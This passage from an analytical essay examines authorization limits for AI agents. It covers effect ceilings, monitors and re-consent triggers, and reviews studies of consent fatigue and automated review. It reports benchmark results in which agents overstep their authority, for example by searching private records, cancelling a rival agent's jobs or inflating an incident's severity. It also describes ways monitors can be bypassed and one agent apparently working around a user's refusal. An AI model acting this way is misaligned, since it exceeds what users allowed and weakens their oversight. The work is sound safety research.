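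*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a less drastic response. It also sets a ceiling that the user declares, but it reassesses the agent's authority after a relevant change instead of assuming that the agent keeps what it had. One option is "selective continuity", in which the agent keeps only the parts of its authority that the existing evidence still supports. Ana's assistant could keep reading her mail while she decided whether to accept the changed drafting tool.

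### Why effects stay below the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent can't take its effects beyond what the user allowed. For each action a, the monitor verifies a set of requested effects, Req(a). The effects that actually follow are Eff(a). The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor has approved.
2. An action has no effects beyond those the monitor verified, so Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a).
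3. All authority in use, including any that the agent passes to another agent, lies within a ceiling that the user set.
4. The agent can't control the monitor.

Under these assumptions, every protected effect lies within at least one ceiling that the user set. The proof is short. The monitor approves an action only if its requested effects lie within the current authority P, and P always lies within B. Therefore

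> Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

and by the first assumption this holds for every protected effect.

The guarantee depends mostly on its assumptions, and the second is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose again that a missing address makes Ana's updated drafting tool send the text. The monitor receives a request to save a draft, so Req(a) = {draft}, and approves it. But Eff(a) = {draft, send}, and sending is outside Ana's ceiling. Zhang and Zhang show that the guarantee can fail without limit in such cases. In their example, a coding agent's test program gains a network connection that the monitor doesn't account for. The monitor approves each run as a local test, and each run transmits data to an outside server, however many times the agent repeats it.

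To prevent this in Ana's case, the monitor would have to sit between the drafting tool and Google, where a request to send looks different from a request to save a draft. If the drafting tool runs on the company's servers, only the company or Google can put a monitor there. Zhang and Zhang assume that an attacker may control the agent, its tools and its memory, but not the monitor. So a monitor run by the company protects Ana from the agent, but she still has to trust the company.

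The theorem also applies to each effect separately. If B includes reading all her mail and answering her sister, the agent can put the doctor's news in a reply to her sister without exceeding the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang leave the choice of B to product designers, organizations and users, who must weigh the protection of a lower ceiling against the interruptions it causes to useful work. They have not yet tested how often a real system would suspend grants unnecessarily.

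### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can make a grant out of date into six classes, with a typical response to each:

- Control state: a new model, instruction, skill or stored memory alters how the agent chooses its actions. Someone should evaluate the agent again, and the grant continues only if its envelope allows this kind of change.
- Capability: the agent gets a new tool, a new access token or a wider set of folders, or a developer changes the code behind an old tool. The monitor recalculates what the agent can bring about, then cuts its authority or asks the user for a limited new grant.
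- Delegation: the agent hands work to another agent, which the user has never evaluated. The second agent should get only the authority that its part of the task requires.
- Task or phase: the agent moves from drafting to sending, or from browsing to buying. Each phase should have its own authority, with a check in between.
- Trust context: text from an email or a web page becomes part of the agent's lasting memory. The software should record where the text came from, restrict what the agent can store and call for a review before any high-impact action.
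- Enforcement: somebody changes the approval settings, the activity log or the means of undoing an action. The agent should stop until someone with higher authority approves the change.

The classes overlap, since a stored memory that works as an instruction belongs to both control state and trust context. Not every change requires asking the user, because many will fall within her envelope.

Enforcement changes are easy to miss because the agent's tools and permissions can stay the same. One example is Claude Code's switch to auto mode as the starting mode. Under Zhang and Zhang's approach, this switch would be a reason to stop and ask, which is stricter than the one-time notice users got.

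Changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. A coding agent might add a software library and later edit a configuration file, and together the two steps might open a connection to the internet. Even if the user's envelope permits both kinds of change, she may not have meant to permit the result. Zhang and Zhang call this "compositional drift" and regard it as the main unsolved problem in their model. Until someone solves it, they recommend that before each action the monitor check everything the agent can now do, not just the latest change.

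### A new model with the same tools

When a company replaces the model and leaves the tools alone, the ceiling still holds and the agent can bring about the same effects as before. Zhang and Zhang let the grant continue without a new decision, unless the user tied it to a particular provider or class of model and the replacement comes from outside it. In that case, the grant is suspended.

Whether users should tie their grants to a model depends on how differently models behave with the same powers. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the same tasks using AuthorizationBench. Agents went beyond their instructions in 15.4 to 23.7 percent of runs, depending on the model. The rate also varied with the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, overstepped in 13.5 percent of runs with OpenAI's agent software and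 18.9 percent with Anthropic's.

A new model can therefore raise or lower the risk of an old grant. How much this matters depends on the ceiling. If Ana's agent can only draft, she can throw away a worse model's drafts, but if it can also send, she may not learn about a mistake until someone replies. It seems reasonable for a drafting grant to survive model updates, and for a grant that includes sending or spending to require at least a notice and perhaps a new decision.

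Any such rule depends on someone noticing the replacement. Companies that run models on their own servers can change them without telling anyone, and Zhang and Zhang offer no general solution.

### A new phase with nothing else changed

A client that compares versions will detect no difference when a coding agent moves from testing on a laptop to pushing its changes to a shared repository, even though the agent's mistakes can now disrupt other people's work.

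This case is manageable because pushing is a different type of effect from editing. The user can include pushing in the ceiling but leave it out of the starting authority, and require her approval before the agent may start pushing. The monitor only has to detect an attempt to update a remote repository, so it doesn't need to understand the task.

Phases are harder to handle when the agent does the same kind of task for higher stakes. Ana's assistant might spend a month drafting thanks for birthday presents and then draft an answer to her landlord's lawyer. Both are drafts in the same mailbox, so the sets don't distinguish them. Software would have to determine whether the new task still serves the purpose she had in mind. Zhang and Zhang leave this to a component they call a semantic oracle, which should refuse uncertain cases, but they don't explain how to build one. Its mistakes would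 cause some unnecessary refusals or let through a task Ana hadn't meant to delegate, but they wouldn't raise the ceiling. As long as she reads her drafts before sending them, the ceiling probably protects her well enough.

### Which changes should trigger a new decision

A re-consent trigger is a kind of change that suspends a grant until the user decides again. Other proposals fix their triggers in advance instead of setting them separately for each grant.

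In Anumati, an agent's consent to a service's usage policy lapses when the service publishes a new policy, when the agent's capabilities change, or when the agent starts acting for a different person. To detect a change in capability, the software computes a fingerprint from the model's name, the list of tools, and settings such as the developer's instructions. Kadaboina includes capability because the agent that understood and accepted a policy may not be the one that now acts under it.

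This resembles Ana's problem in reverse, because in Anumati the agent consents to a service's rules on its user's behalf. When a trigger fires, the agent reads the policy again, and the user may never hear about it. Kadaboina has some reason not to rely on people here. Kadaboina once built a system that made users accept new terms before they could continue, and the median visitor spent less than four seconds on it. If the capability trigger were applied to a user's own grant, it would fire far too often, because even rewording a tool description could change the fingerprint. The agent also reports its own fingerprint, which the service can't verify.

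*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes something closer to a grant from the user. The paper is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expires on 15 December 2026. The user signs a receipt containing lists of permitted and forbidden actions, an expiry date and a fingerprint of the developer's instructions to the agent. The receipt can also include fingerprints of the agent's tools and model. Before each action, the software checks that all of these still match.

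Nelson distinguishes two ways the model fingerprint can stop matching. If the developer has switched to a different model or changed its instructions or settings, the software blocks the agent. If the provider has released a new version under the same model name, the software by default pauses the agent until the user approves the new version. The developer can choose to block such updates outright, but this is a developer setting, not one of the user's terms.

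| What changes | Zhang and Zhang | Kadaboina | Nelson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool's definition | Grant stops if the envelope excludes the change | Agent reviews the service's policy again | Agent stops, if the receipt covers tools |
| The model's version | Grant stops if the envelope excludes the change | Agent reviews the policy again | Agent stops until the user approves, if the receipt covers the model |
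| The service's policy | Not covered | Agent reviews the new policy | Not covered |
| The phase of the task | Grant stops if the envelope excludes the change | Not covered | Agent stops only if the new action isn't on the list |
| Time or use | Optional limit on the number of actions | Optional expiry date | Expiry date, and sessions of at most 25 hours |

Nelson's scheme would exhaust anyone who used an assistant for months. Correcting a typo in any tool's description changes the tool fingerprint and stops the agent, and the 25-hour limit would require the user to approve a new session roughly every day. Yet if a provider altered the model but kept its version label, the model fingerprint would stay the same, because it is computed from details such as the model's name and version label, not from the model itself.

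Nelson also suggests a way to decide what a grant should permit. The agent first performs the task in a simulation with made-up data, while the software records every operation the agent attempts. The user then gets a plain summary, with warnings about risky operations such as payments and deletions, and removes whatever she doesn't want. This could help people choose a ceiling, a question Zhang and Zhang leave open. But she may accept whatever the agent happened to do, including steps the task never required.

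Of these approaches, Zhang and Zhang's seems the best suited to people, because it interrupts the user only for changes that the user's own grant doesn't cover. The fingerprints are still useful for detecting changes, but the user doesn't have to be interrupted each time one is detected.

### Whether unused powers do any harm

These limits and conditions may be unnecessary if the agent does only what Ana asks. The power to send would then do her no harm, while suspended grants and extra questions would take up her time. Researchers have recently tested whether agents leave alone the powers they haven't been told to use.

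Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench from 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. It has 286 tasks, each with a list of actions that the user had not authorized. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent is able to post on the forum from the user's account but doesn't have permission to do so. In every task, no access control blocks the forbidden action, and the agent can finish without it. The researchers ran each task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs.

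Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2 percent of the runs. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent of runs) than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6 percent). They also overstepped about as often when the action would do direct harm as when it wouldn't, which suggests that their overreach wasn't limited to trivial matters.

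*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation even closer to Ana's. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and gives it the contact record it needs. To improve the draft, the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The benchmark has 648 such tasks. Each can be completed by a permitted route but also offers a tempting shortcut that the agent has no permission to take.

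Among 13 models, the most capable took a forbidden shortcut in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92 percent of its tasks and took a forbidden shortcut in 57 percent of its runs. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest rate, at 3 percent, but it completed 27 percent of the tasks, so it may have stayed within bounds mainly by doing little. The shortcuts were rarely necessary, since in 86 percent of the tasks analysed at least one run completed the task without one. The most common violation was collecting more data than the task allowed, usually early in the run.

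Neither benchmark measures how often this happens in ordinary use. AuthorizationBench started from cases in which agents had already misbehaved. Cao and colleagues generally kept a task only if the agent took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs, and they describe the result as a stress test. A reviewer checked 20 of their tasks and found the permitted route workable in only 70 percent. The benchmarks do show that capable models often use a power they have no authority to use when it looks helpful, which is enough to refute the claim that such powers can be ignored.

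A third experiment gives the objection some support. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, put two copies of the same model in charge of separate software releases that competed for the same machines. Each agent's tools also let it cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether the software listed interference with the other release as an available action, and whether it stated what the agent would gain.

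When the software didn't list the action, none of the three models interfered in any of the 52 runs under each condition, although the tool was always available. In a smaller pilot in a different setting, though, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs without a listing. When there was competition and the software listed the action and stated a gain, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. These agents therefore used the power mainly when the software presented it differently. A company could make such a change in any update, perhaps by adding "send now" to a list of suggested next steps. The agent's permissions would stay the same, so comparing them would not reveal the change. Unused powers in Ana's grant would then be harmless only until someone drew the agent's attention to them.

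Newer models may be more restrained. In Kanchi's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't interfere in any of 100 runs, though Opus may have realized that it was being tested. They mostly cited harm and fairness to the other agent as their reasons, and much less often said that the other release wasn't theirs. A model that reasons this way might still use an unauthorized power when it sees no harm in doing so.

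Kanchi also tested limits enforced from outside, in a second setting where each agent handled one security incident. A monitor that rejected any action on the other agent's incident stopped all interference. Without the monitor, the other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. This happened in no runs with the monitor. But an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to get ahead in the queue, because that was within its authority. An effect ceiling has the same weakness, since an agent that is kept from sending Ana's mail could still write her a misleading draft.

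On AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their authorization in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, since more careful agents may also ask more often. The user was also simulated, and it answered every question and refused every unauthorized proposal. A real person who gets such questions all day may be less careful.

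## Evidence that people stop reading repeated requests

Most of the safeguards described so far end by asking the user for approval. When a tool's powers grow, or a change falls outside the limits Ana set, the software stops and asks her. This protects her only if she reads the question and is free to say no. The usual explanation for careless approvals is consent fatigue, the decline in attention as requests repeat, but there are others.

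Strictly speaking, consent fatigue is a form of habituation, a weaker response to something because it has become familiar. People also approve carelessly when they can't learn from a request what will happen, or when refusing would stop their work. Anyone designing a re-consent request needs to know which of these causes applies. Asking less often should reduce habituation, but it won't make an unclear request understandable. Even rare, clear requests don't help users who must approve them to keep working.

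### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the most direct test with AI agents. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a dedicated test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

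Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. About 17 percent refused when it came early in a session, and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with consent fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been people who clicked faster from the start.

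Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the approvals, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command early on. Some may have arrived with a habit of approving requests without reading them. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people can be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it looks like ones they know. Others may not have understood the command or cared what it did.

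The testers may have been indifferent. They had none of their own work to lose, could reasonably assume that a vendor's test environment was safe, and may have wanted to finish. A developer with a production database open would probably check more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, which would make the real figure worse. The decline over the session is therefore more informative than the 13.6 percent, since any indifference was presumably there from the start.

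Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. Willison, a programmer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, from the makers of the code editor Cursor, also describes people who stop reading after enough prompts, but Cursor was launching an automated reviewer too.

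### What approval rates can and can't show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Neither figure proves much alone, because if 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads every word will also approve 97 of them. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known.

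The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes how the agent would carry out a task, so the user can compare it with what she wanted done without decoding a command. She also sees far fewer plans than prompts, and she can easily change course at that point.

This suggests asking less often, about larger matters. Ana's assistant could ask her once whether it may start sending mail in her name, instead of asking about each tool that makes sending possible. But the 39 percent doesn't measure caution. A developer who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong software library has read it, but she might still have missed a risk to her data. People who ask for a plan are also likely to want to review one. And a larger question covers more steps, so a user may accept nine good ones and miss a bad tenth. Approving a plan limits the agent only if something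 outside the agent, such as an effect ceiling, enforces the plan.

Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It says 5 percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

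These rules matter more than careless clicks when an agent's powers grow. A careless click approves one command, but a rule that allows all Python code also covers whatever the agent later learns to do in Python. Tired users may therefore grant the broadest permissions, which are more likely to cover powers the agent gains later.

New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes as a sign that oversight changes form instead of disappearing. Watching the agent and stopping it may suit a programmer whose changes are easy to undo, but it suits Ana less well because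 an email has already been sent by the time she sees it.

### Prompts that don't reveal the effect

Public reports of damaged files show how often the other two causes contribute. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user or the settings had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the action would do. (Six reports involved both.)

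In most of the 80 cases, no prompt appeared, so the user did not click through one without reading it. Zhong and colleagues say that such users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. That many prompts is the usual setting for habituation, but it also leaves users with no practical alternative to accepting the risk. In one report, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

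Careful reading would not have helped users with some of the 31 uninformative prompts. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a dense shell script and included an option to stop future requests for approval of the editing command the script used.

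User review was the least common of the three sources of trouble. The model's own errors contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the surrounding software contributed to 218. The collection isn't a sample of ordinary use, and 83 of the reports describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. It does show that a count of bad approvals shouldn't be treated as a count of inattentive people.

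An experiment on prompt wording supports this. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers each to approve or deny 12 agent actions, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent has already copied raw invoice rows into a file and now asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request itself does not show that the action is unsafe.

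Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
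| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People have little time to grow tired over twelve decisions, so much of the 55 percent probably came from the prompt rather than fatigue. Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals. The last version's advantage over the log is uncertain because the data are also compatible with no difference, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They did not test whether the clearer prompt still works on its fiftieth appearance. It takes about twice as long to answer as the short one, which would tempt a busy user to skip it.

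### How software practitioners describe their decisions

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

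The gap between the 47.7 percent who said they read carefully and the 13.6 percent who refused a dangerous command is large, but the figures come from different people in different settings. People also tend to overrate how careful they are. The survey recruited from the researchers' contacts and online communities, so it may overrepresent people with strong views about permissions.

The interviews help explain why attention lapses. One practitioner had worried about permissions at first but became habituated because the requests were all similar, and said "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of delegating. A third, with three hours left to deliver a piece of work, had little time for careful review and would read nothing, then test the result afterwards.

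Refusing can also seem pointless. After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Someone with that experience has less reason to read the next request.

In the survey, 76.6 percent of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it works badly when a tool's powers expand silently. Ana's updated drafting tool keeps its name, so a request to use it looks neither risky nor unexpected.

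### The older record

Researchers found the same pattern on phones long before AI agents. Android used to list an app's permissions at installation, and users who objected could cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether people noticed, understood and acted on these lists. In a laboratory experiment, 17 percent of participants looked at the permissions during installation and 42 percent were unaware of them, according to a presentation by one of the researchers (Egelman, 2012). In an online survey, 17.5 percent said they looked.

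Repetition can't fully explain this either, because people who didn't know about the permissions had never grown tired of reading them. People who wanted the app also gained little from the list, since they could refuse a permission only by giving up the app.

Cookie notices added far more repetition, appearing so often and in such similar forms that few people can react afresh to each one. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that people accept consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate.

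Brain imaging offers a partial explanation. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, used functional MRI to study responses to repeated warnings. In repetition suppression, the brain responds less to a stimulus each time it returns. A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, reports that activity in the brain's visual areas drops as early as the second viewing. It also describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 over three exposures.

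A weaker response to a repeated message isn't necessarily a mistake, since people don't need to study a message they have already understood. It becomes dangerous when the message changes but looks the same. In two seconds, a person can recognize a familiar box but might not notice that "save draft" now reads "send". Attackers could exploit this. According to the Singapore Consensus, Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

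### A small attention budget

The SchemaCaps rule, under which a client asks again when an update widens a tool's input schema, would have produced 645 questions for 39 servers over 21 months. For a user who has connected ten average servers, this works out as

> 10 × 645 ÷ (39 × 21) ≈ 8 questions a month

If she spends 33 seconds on each question, the median time for Hossain's clearest prompt, she will spend a little over four minutes a month reading them. That estimate uses the average across all servers in the sample, but 605 of the 645 questions came from the 15 third-party servers. Ten servers like those would produce about 19 questions a month, which would take her nearly 11 minutes to read.

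If she also answers 50 ordinary permission prompts on each of 20 working days, that adds 1,000 a month. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people supervising a simulated agent. Participants who had to rule on all 18 of its actions took about 8 seconds over each and still approved 40.3 percent of those that went beyond the task. At that pace, the ordinary prompts would take her more than two hours a month. The eight re-consent questions would make up less than 1 percent of everything she had to answer.

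Re-consent questions are unlikely to exhaust anyone by themselves, but people overlook them because they appear among so many routine prompts. A client could reduce this problem by cutting the routine prompts and by making questions about new powers look different, since habituation carries over between things that look alike.

The client would also have to group its questions. If it asked separately about each of the 37 tools that one server widened in the same way, and the user read each question for 33 seconds, she would need about 20 minutes, and nobody will spend that long. She would learn more if the client asked once and explained that 37 tools now accept file locations on her computer.

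The estimate leaves a good deal out:

- It excludes newly added tools, which would raise the average from 8 questions a month to 19.
- Ameur and colleagues sampled at most 20 releases of each server, so a client checking every release might ask more often.
- They didn't cover servers that clients reach over the web, which many consumer assistants use.
- A new model, a new phase of a task or a change to the assistant's permission mode produces no question under this rule.

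Popular servers may also change more often than the ones a particular person uses. The calculation is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

### What an unread approval permits

Suppose the company does ask Ana about its updated drafting tool. The request arrives after fifty others, in the same grey box, and she clicks "Allow" without reading it. On one view, she has permitted nothing new, because even the minimal account of understanding requires her to know what the company wants her to permit, and she doesn't. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, she has given effective consent under the company's rules without autonomously authorizing anything.

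As a general rule, this view goes too far. It would also invalidate her fifty earlier approvals, most of which she would stand by, and it would let anyone disown a choice by declining to read the request. Some people, like the practitioner who stopped caring, know they aren't reading and knowingly take a risk. If people can validly consent while knowing they are uninformed, those approvals may be valid, at least for the kind of command the practitioner had come to expect.

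The agent either has permission to send the letter or doesn't, but Ana's click can be weak evidence that she meant to give that permission. On Dougherty's evidential account, the evidence must be stronger when a misunderstanding would do more harm. An unread click could then be enough for listing the files in a folder but not for mailing a doctor's letter to a stranger, even though she did the same thing both times.

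Dougherty's principle also covers what the asker could have learned by inquiring. A company that records every click can already see how quickly people answer and how rarely they refuse. If its own experiment shows that 5 in 100 people refuse a dangerous command after 50 prompts, it can't honestly treat the next click as a considered yes. The company also decides how many prompts to show, how to word them and what a user loses by refusing.

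If an employee slipped the deed to the boss's house into a pile of fifty expense forms and the boss signed them all, no one would let the employee keep the house, even though the boss should have read them. A software company may not want to trick anyone, but like the employee, it knows that the signature is weak evidence of what the signer wanted.

The most defensible view is probably that an unread approval covers what the user could reasonably expect such a request to contain, and that whoever asked is responsible for anything beyond it. Ana's click lets the tool keep drafting mail but not send it. Much more of the responsibility would be hers if the company had used a separate screen that plainly said the tool could now send her mail to anyone and had a button for keeping drafts only, and she had clicked through it without reading.

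Reading the requests wouldn't always have helped. When a prompt shows only "python3 setup.py", the user hasn't agreed to the effects hidden in the file, even if she read the prompt carefully, and whoever asked is responsible for them. A user who would lose her drafts if she refused may read every word and still give an approval that is hardly voluntary.

Even if a click no longer protected companies, they would still have a reason to ask before adding a power, because a company that adds one without asking is answerable for all of it. But the company has to ask well, since it gains nothing by asking fifty times in a form that people ignore.

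Approvals that users give without reading are also a poor guide to what they will want later. Salerno and colleagues argue that software shouldn't take repeated clicks on "allow" as proof that the user wants the same decision made for her in future, because the clicks may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Anthropic describes a similar error in its automated reviewer, which sometimes finds "approval-shaped evidence" in a session, such as consent to a similar action, without checking whether it covers the current action.

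A company can test whether its users still read approval requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often people refuse, and planting harmless but plainly wrong proposals that the software blocks before they take effect. It notes that if approval has become a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy allows. If nearly everyone approved the planted proposals, the company would know that the company, rather than its users, was making the decisions.

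## Standing rules and automated review in place of asking

If people approve fifty prompts without reading them, the software could ask less often. It could instead apply a standing rule, which the user writes once, each time the agent acts, or have an AI model review actions in the user's place. Both methods could also help when an agent's powers grow. If Ana had a rule against sending email, it would apply to a sending tool her assistant acquired next year. A reviewing model could check that tool's first email before it went out.

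### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan compared both replacements with ordinary prompts in a preregistered experiment. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including handling the morning's mail, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. Eleven actions were needed for the assistant's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and counted as overreach. These included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

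One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had already sorted the actions, letting eight run and passing ten to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approving each action | Model review | User's own rules |
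|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

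The 53.9 percent for model review is the share of overreach actions that participants refused. The model itself refused nothing. It passed all seven overreach actions to the participants and spared them eight prompts about harmless actions, though Yan reused a single set of 18 model decisions for everyone.

### Why the rules settled so little

The 35 people in the third group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most decisions therefore came back to the participants during the day, and they often said yes. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them by hand, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

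Choosing "ask" was often sensible because the categories were broad. A participant who wrote "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride she had requested. Before the task, participants had also judged two examples from each category, and when their two answers differed, they usually went on to choose "ask". But breadth doesn't explain every choice of "ask". All the private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate action, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that all of those actions would be overreach.

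It is harder to explain why people with rules approved so much more of what they saw. Part of the reason could be that the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so dropped out of the count. That can't explain the higher approval of the lounge pass, though, because 31 of the 35 were prompted about it. Of the 35, 19 approved it, compared with 11 of the 34 who reviewed each action individually. Perhaps people who have just written rules assume that anything that reaches them has already passed a check, but Yan's data can't confirm that.

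Not every approval was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do. A user who approves such a call has authorized it, and she may be glad of the suggestion. The reversals are more worrying. Participants with an "ask" rule faced 56 cases of a kind of overreach that they had said before the task the assistant should never commit, and they approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have been approving requests without reading them.

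The experiment was also only a simulation, with no real money or mail, and took about 11 minutes on average. Yan extended recruitment for the rules group alone, so the later participants weren't randomly assigned. The gap between rules and individual approval was similar in the initial randomized sample, at 25 points, but that sample had only 16 people in the rules group. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the gap doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. But it is evidence against the hope that people will settle matters in advance if software lets them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who blocked the least.

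### Standing rules when the tools change

A rule about consequences, such as "never send", can apply to tools added after the user wrote it, but the software has to recognize which tools the rule covers. Yan built a program that has a language model label each tool from its name, description and input schema. In a simulation of "never" rules on 120 tools, the program failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that a rule should have blocked. In repeated runs on ten difficult tools, the action labels for five of them varied.

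Such a program could protect Ana if it relabelled her drafting tool after the update and detected the new address field. If it reused the old label, her rule against sending wouldn't apply. Like SchemaCaps, it would also miss a change in behaviour that didn't change the schema.

An "allow" rule has the opposite problem because, like the broad shell rules described earlier, it also covers powers the agent gains later. Few participants took that risk, but few were willing to write "never" either, so if people have to build an effect ceiling by forbidding things, most may leave it unfinished. Users would have less to do if the ceiling started low and they raised it when they wanted more.

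Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules as it learns. After the user approves several messages to one person, it might offer to allow messages to that person without asking and keep asking about others. The user would confirm the rule herself.

### What auto mode reviews

Claude Code's auto mode gives most approvals to a second model, called the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software deals with each action in a fixed order:

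1. If one of the user's own rules covers the action, the software normally follows it. A rule to ask still produces a prompt.
2. Otherwise, it lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

Approval requests skip the classifier and go to the user if an organization requires a person to approve a connected tool or a developer has marked a tool as needing the user's consent.

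The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and the classifier reasons at length only about those. Anthropic's engineers instruct it to decide whether the user authorized an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them.

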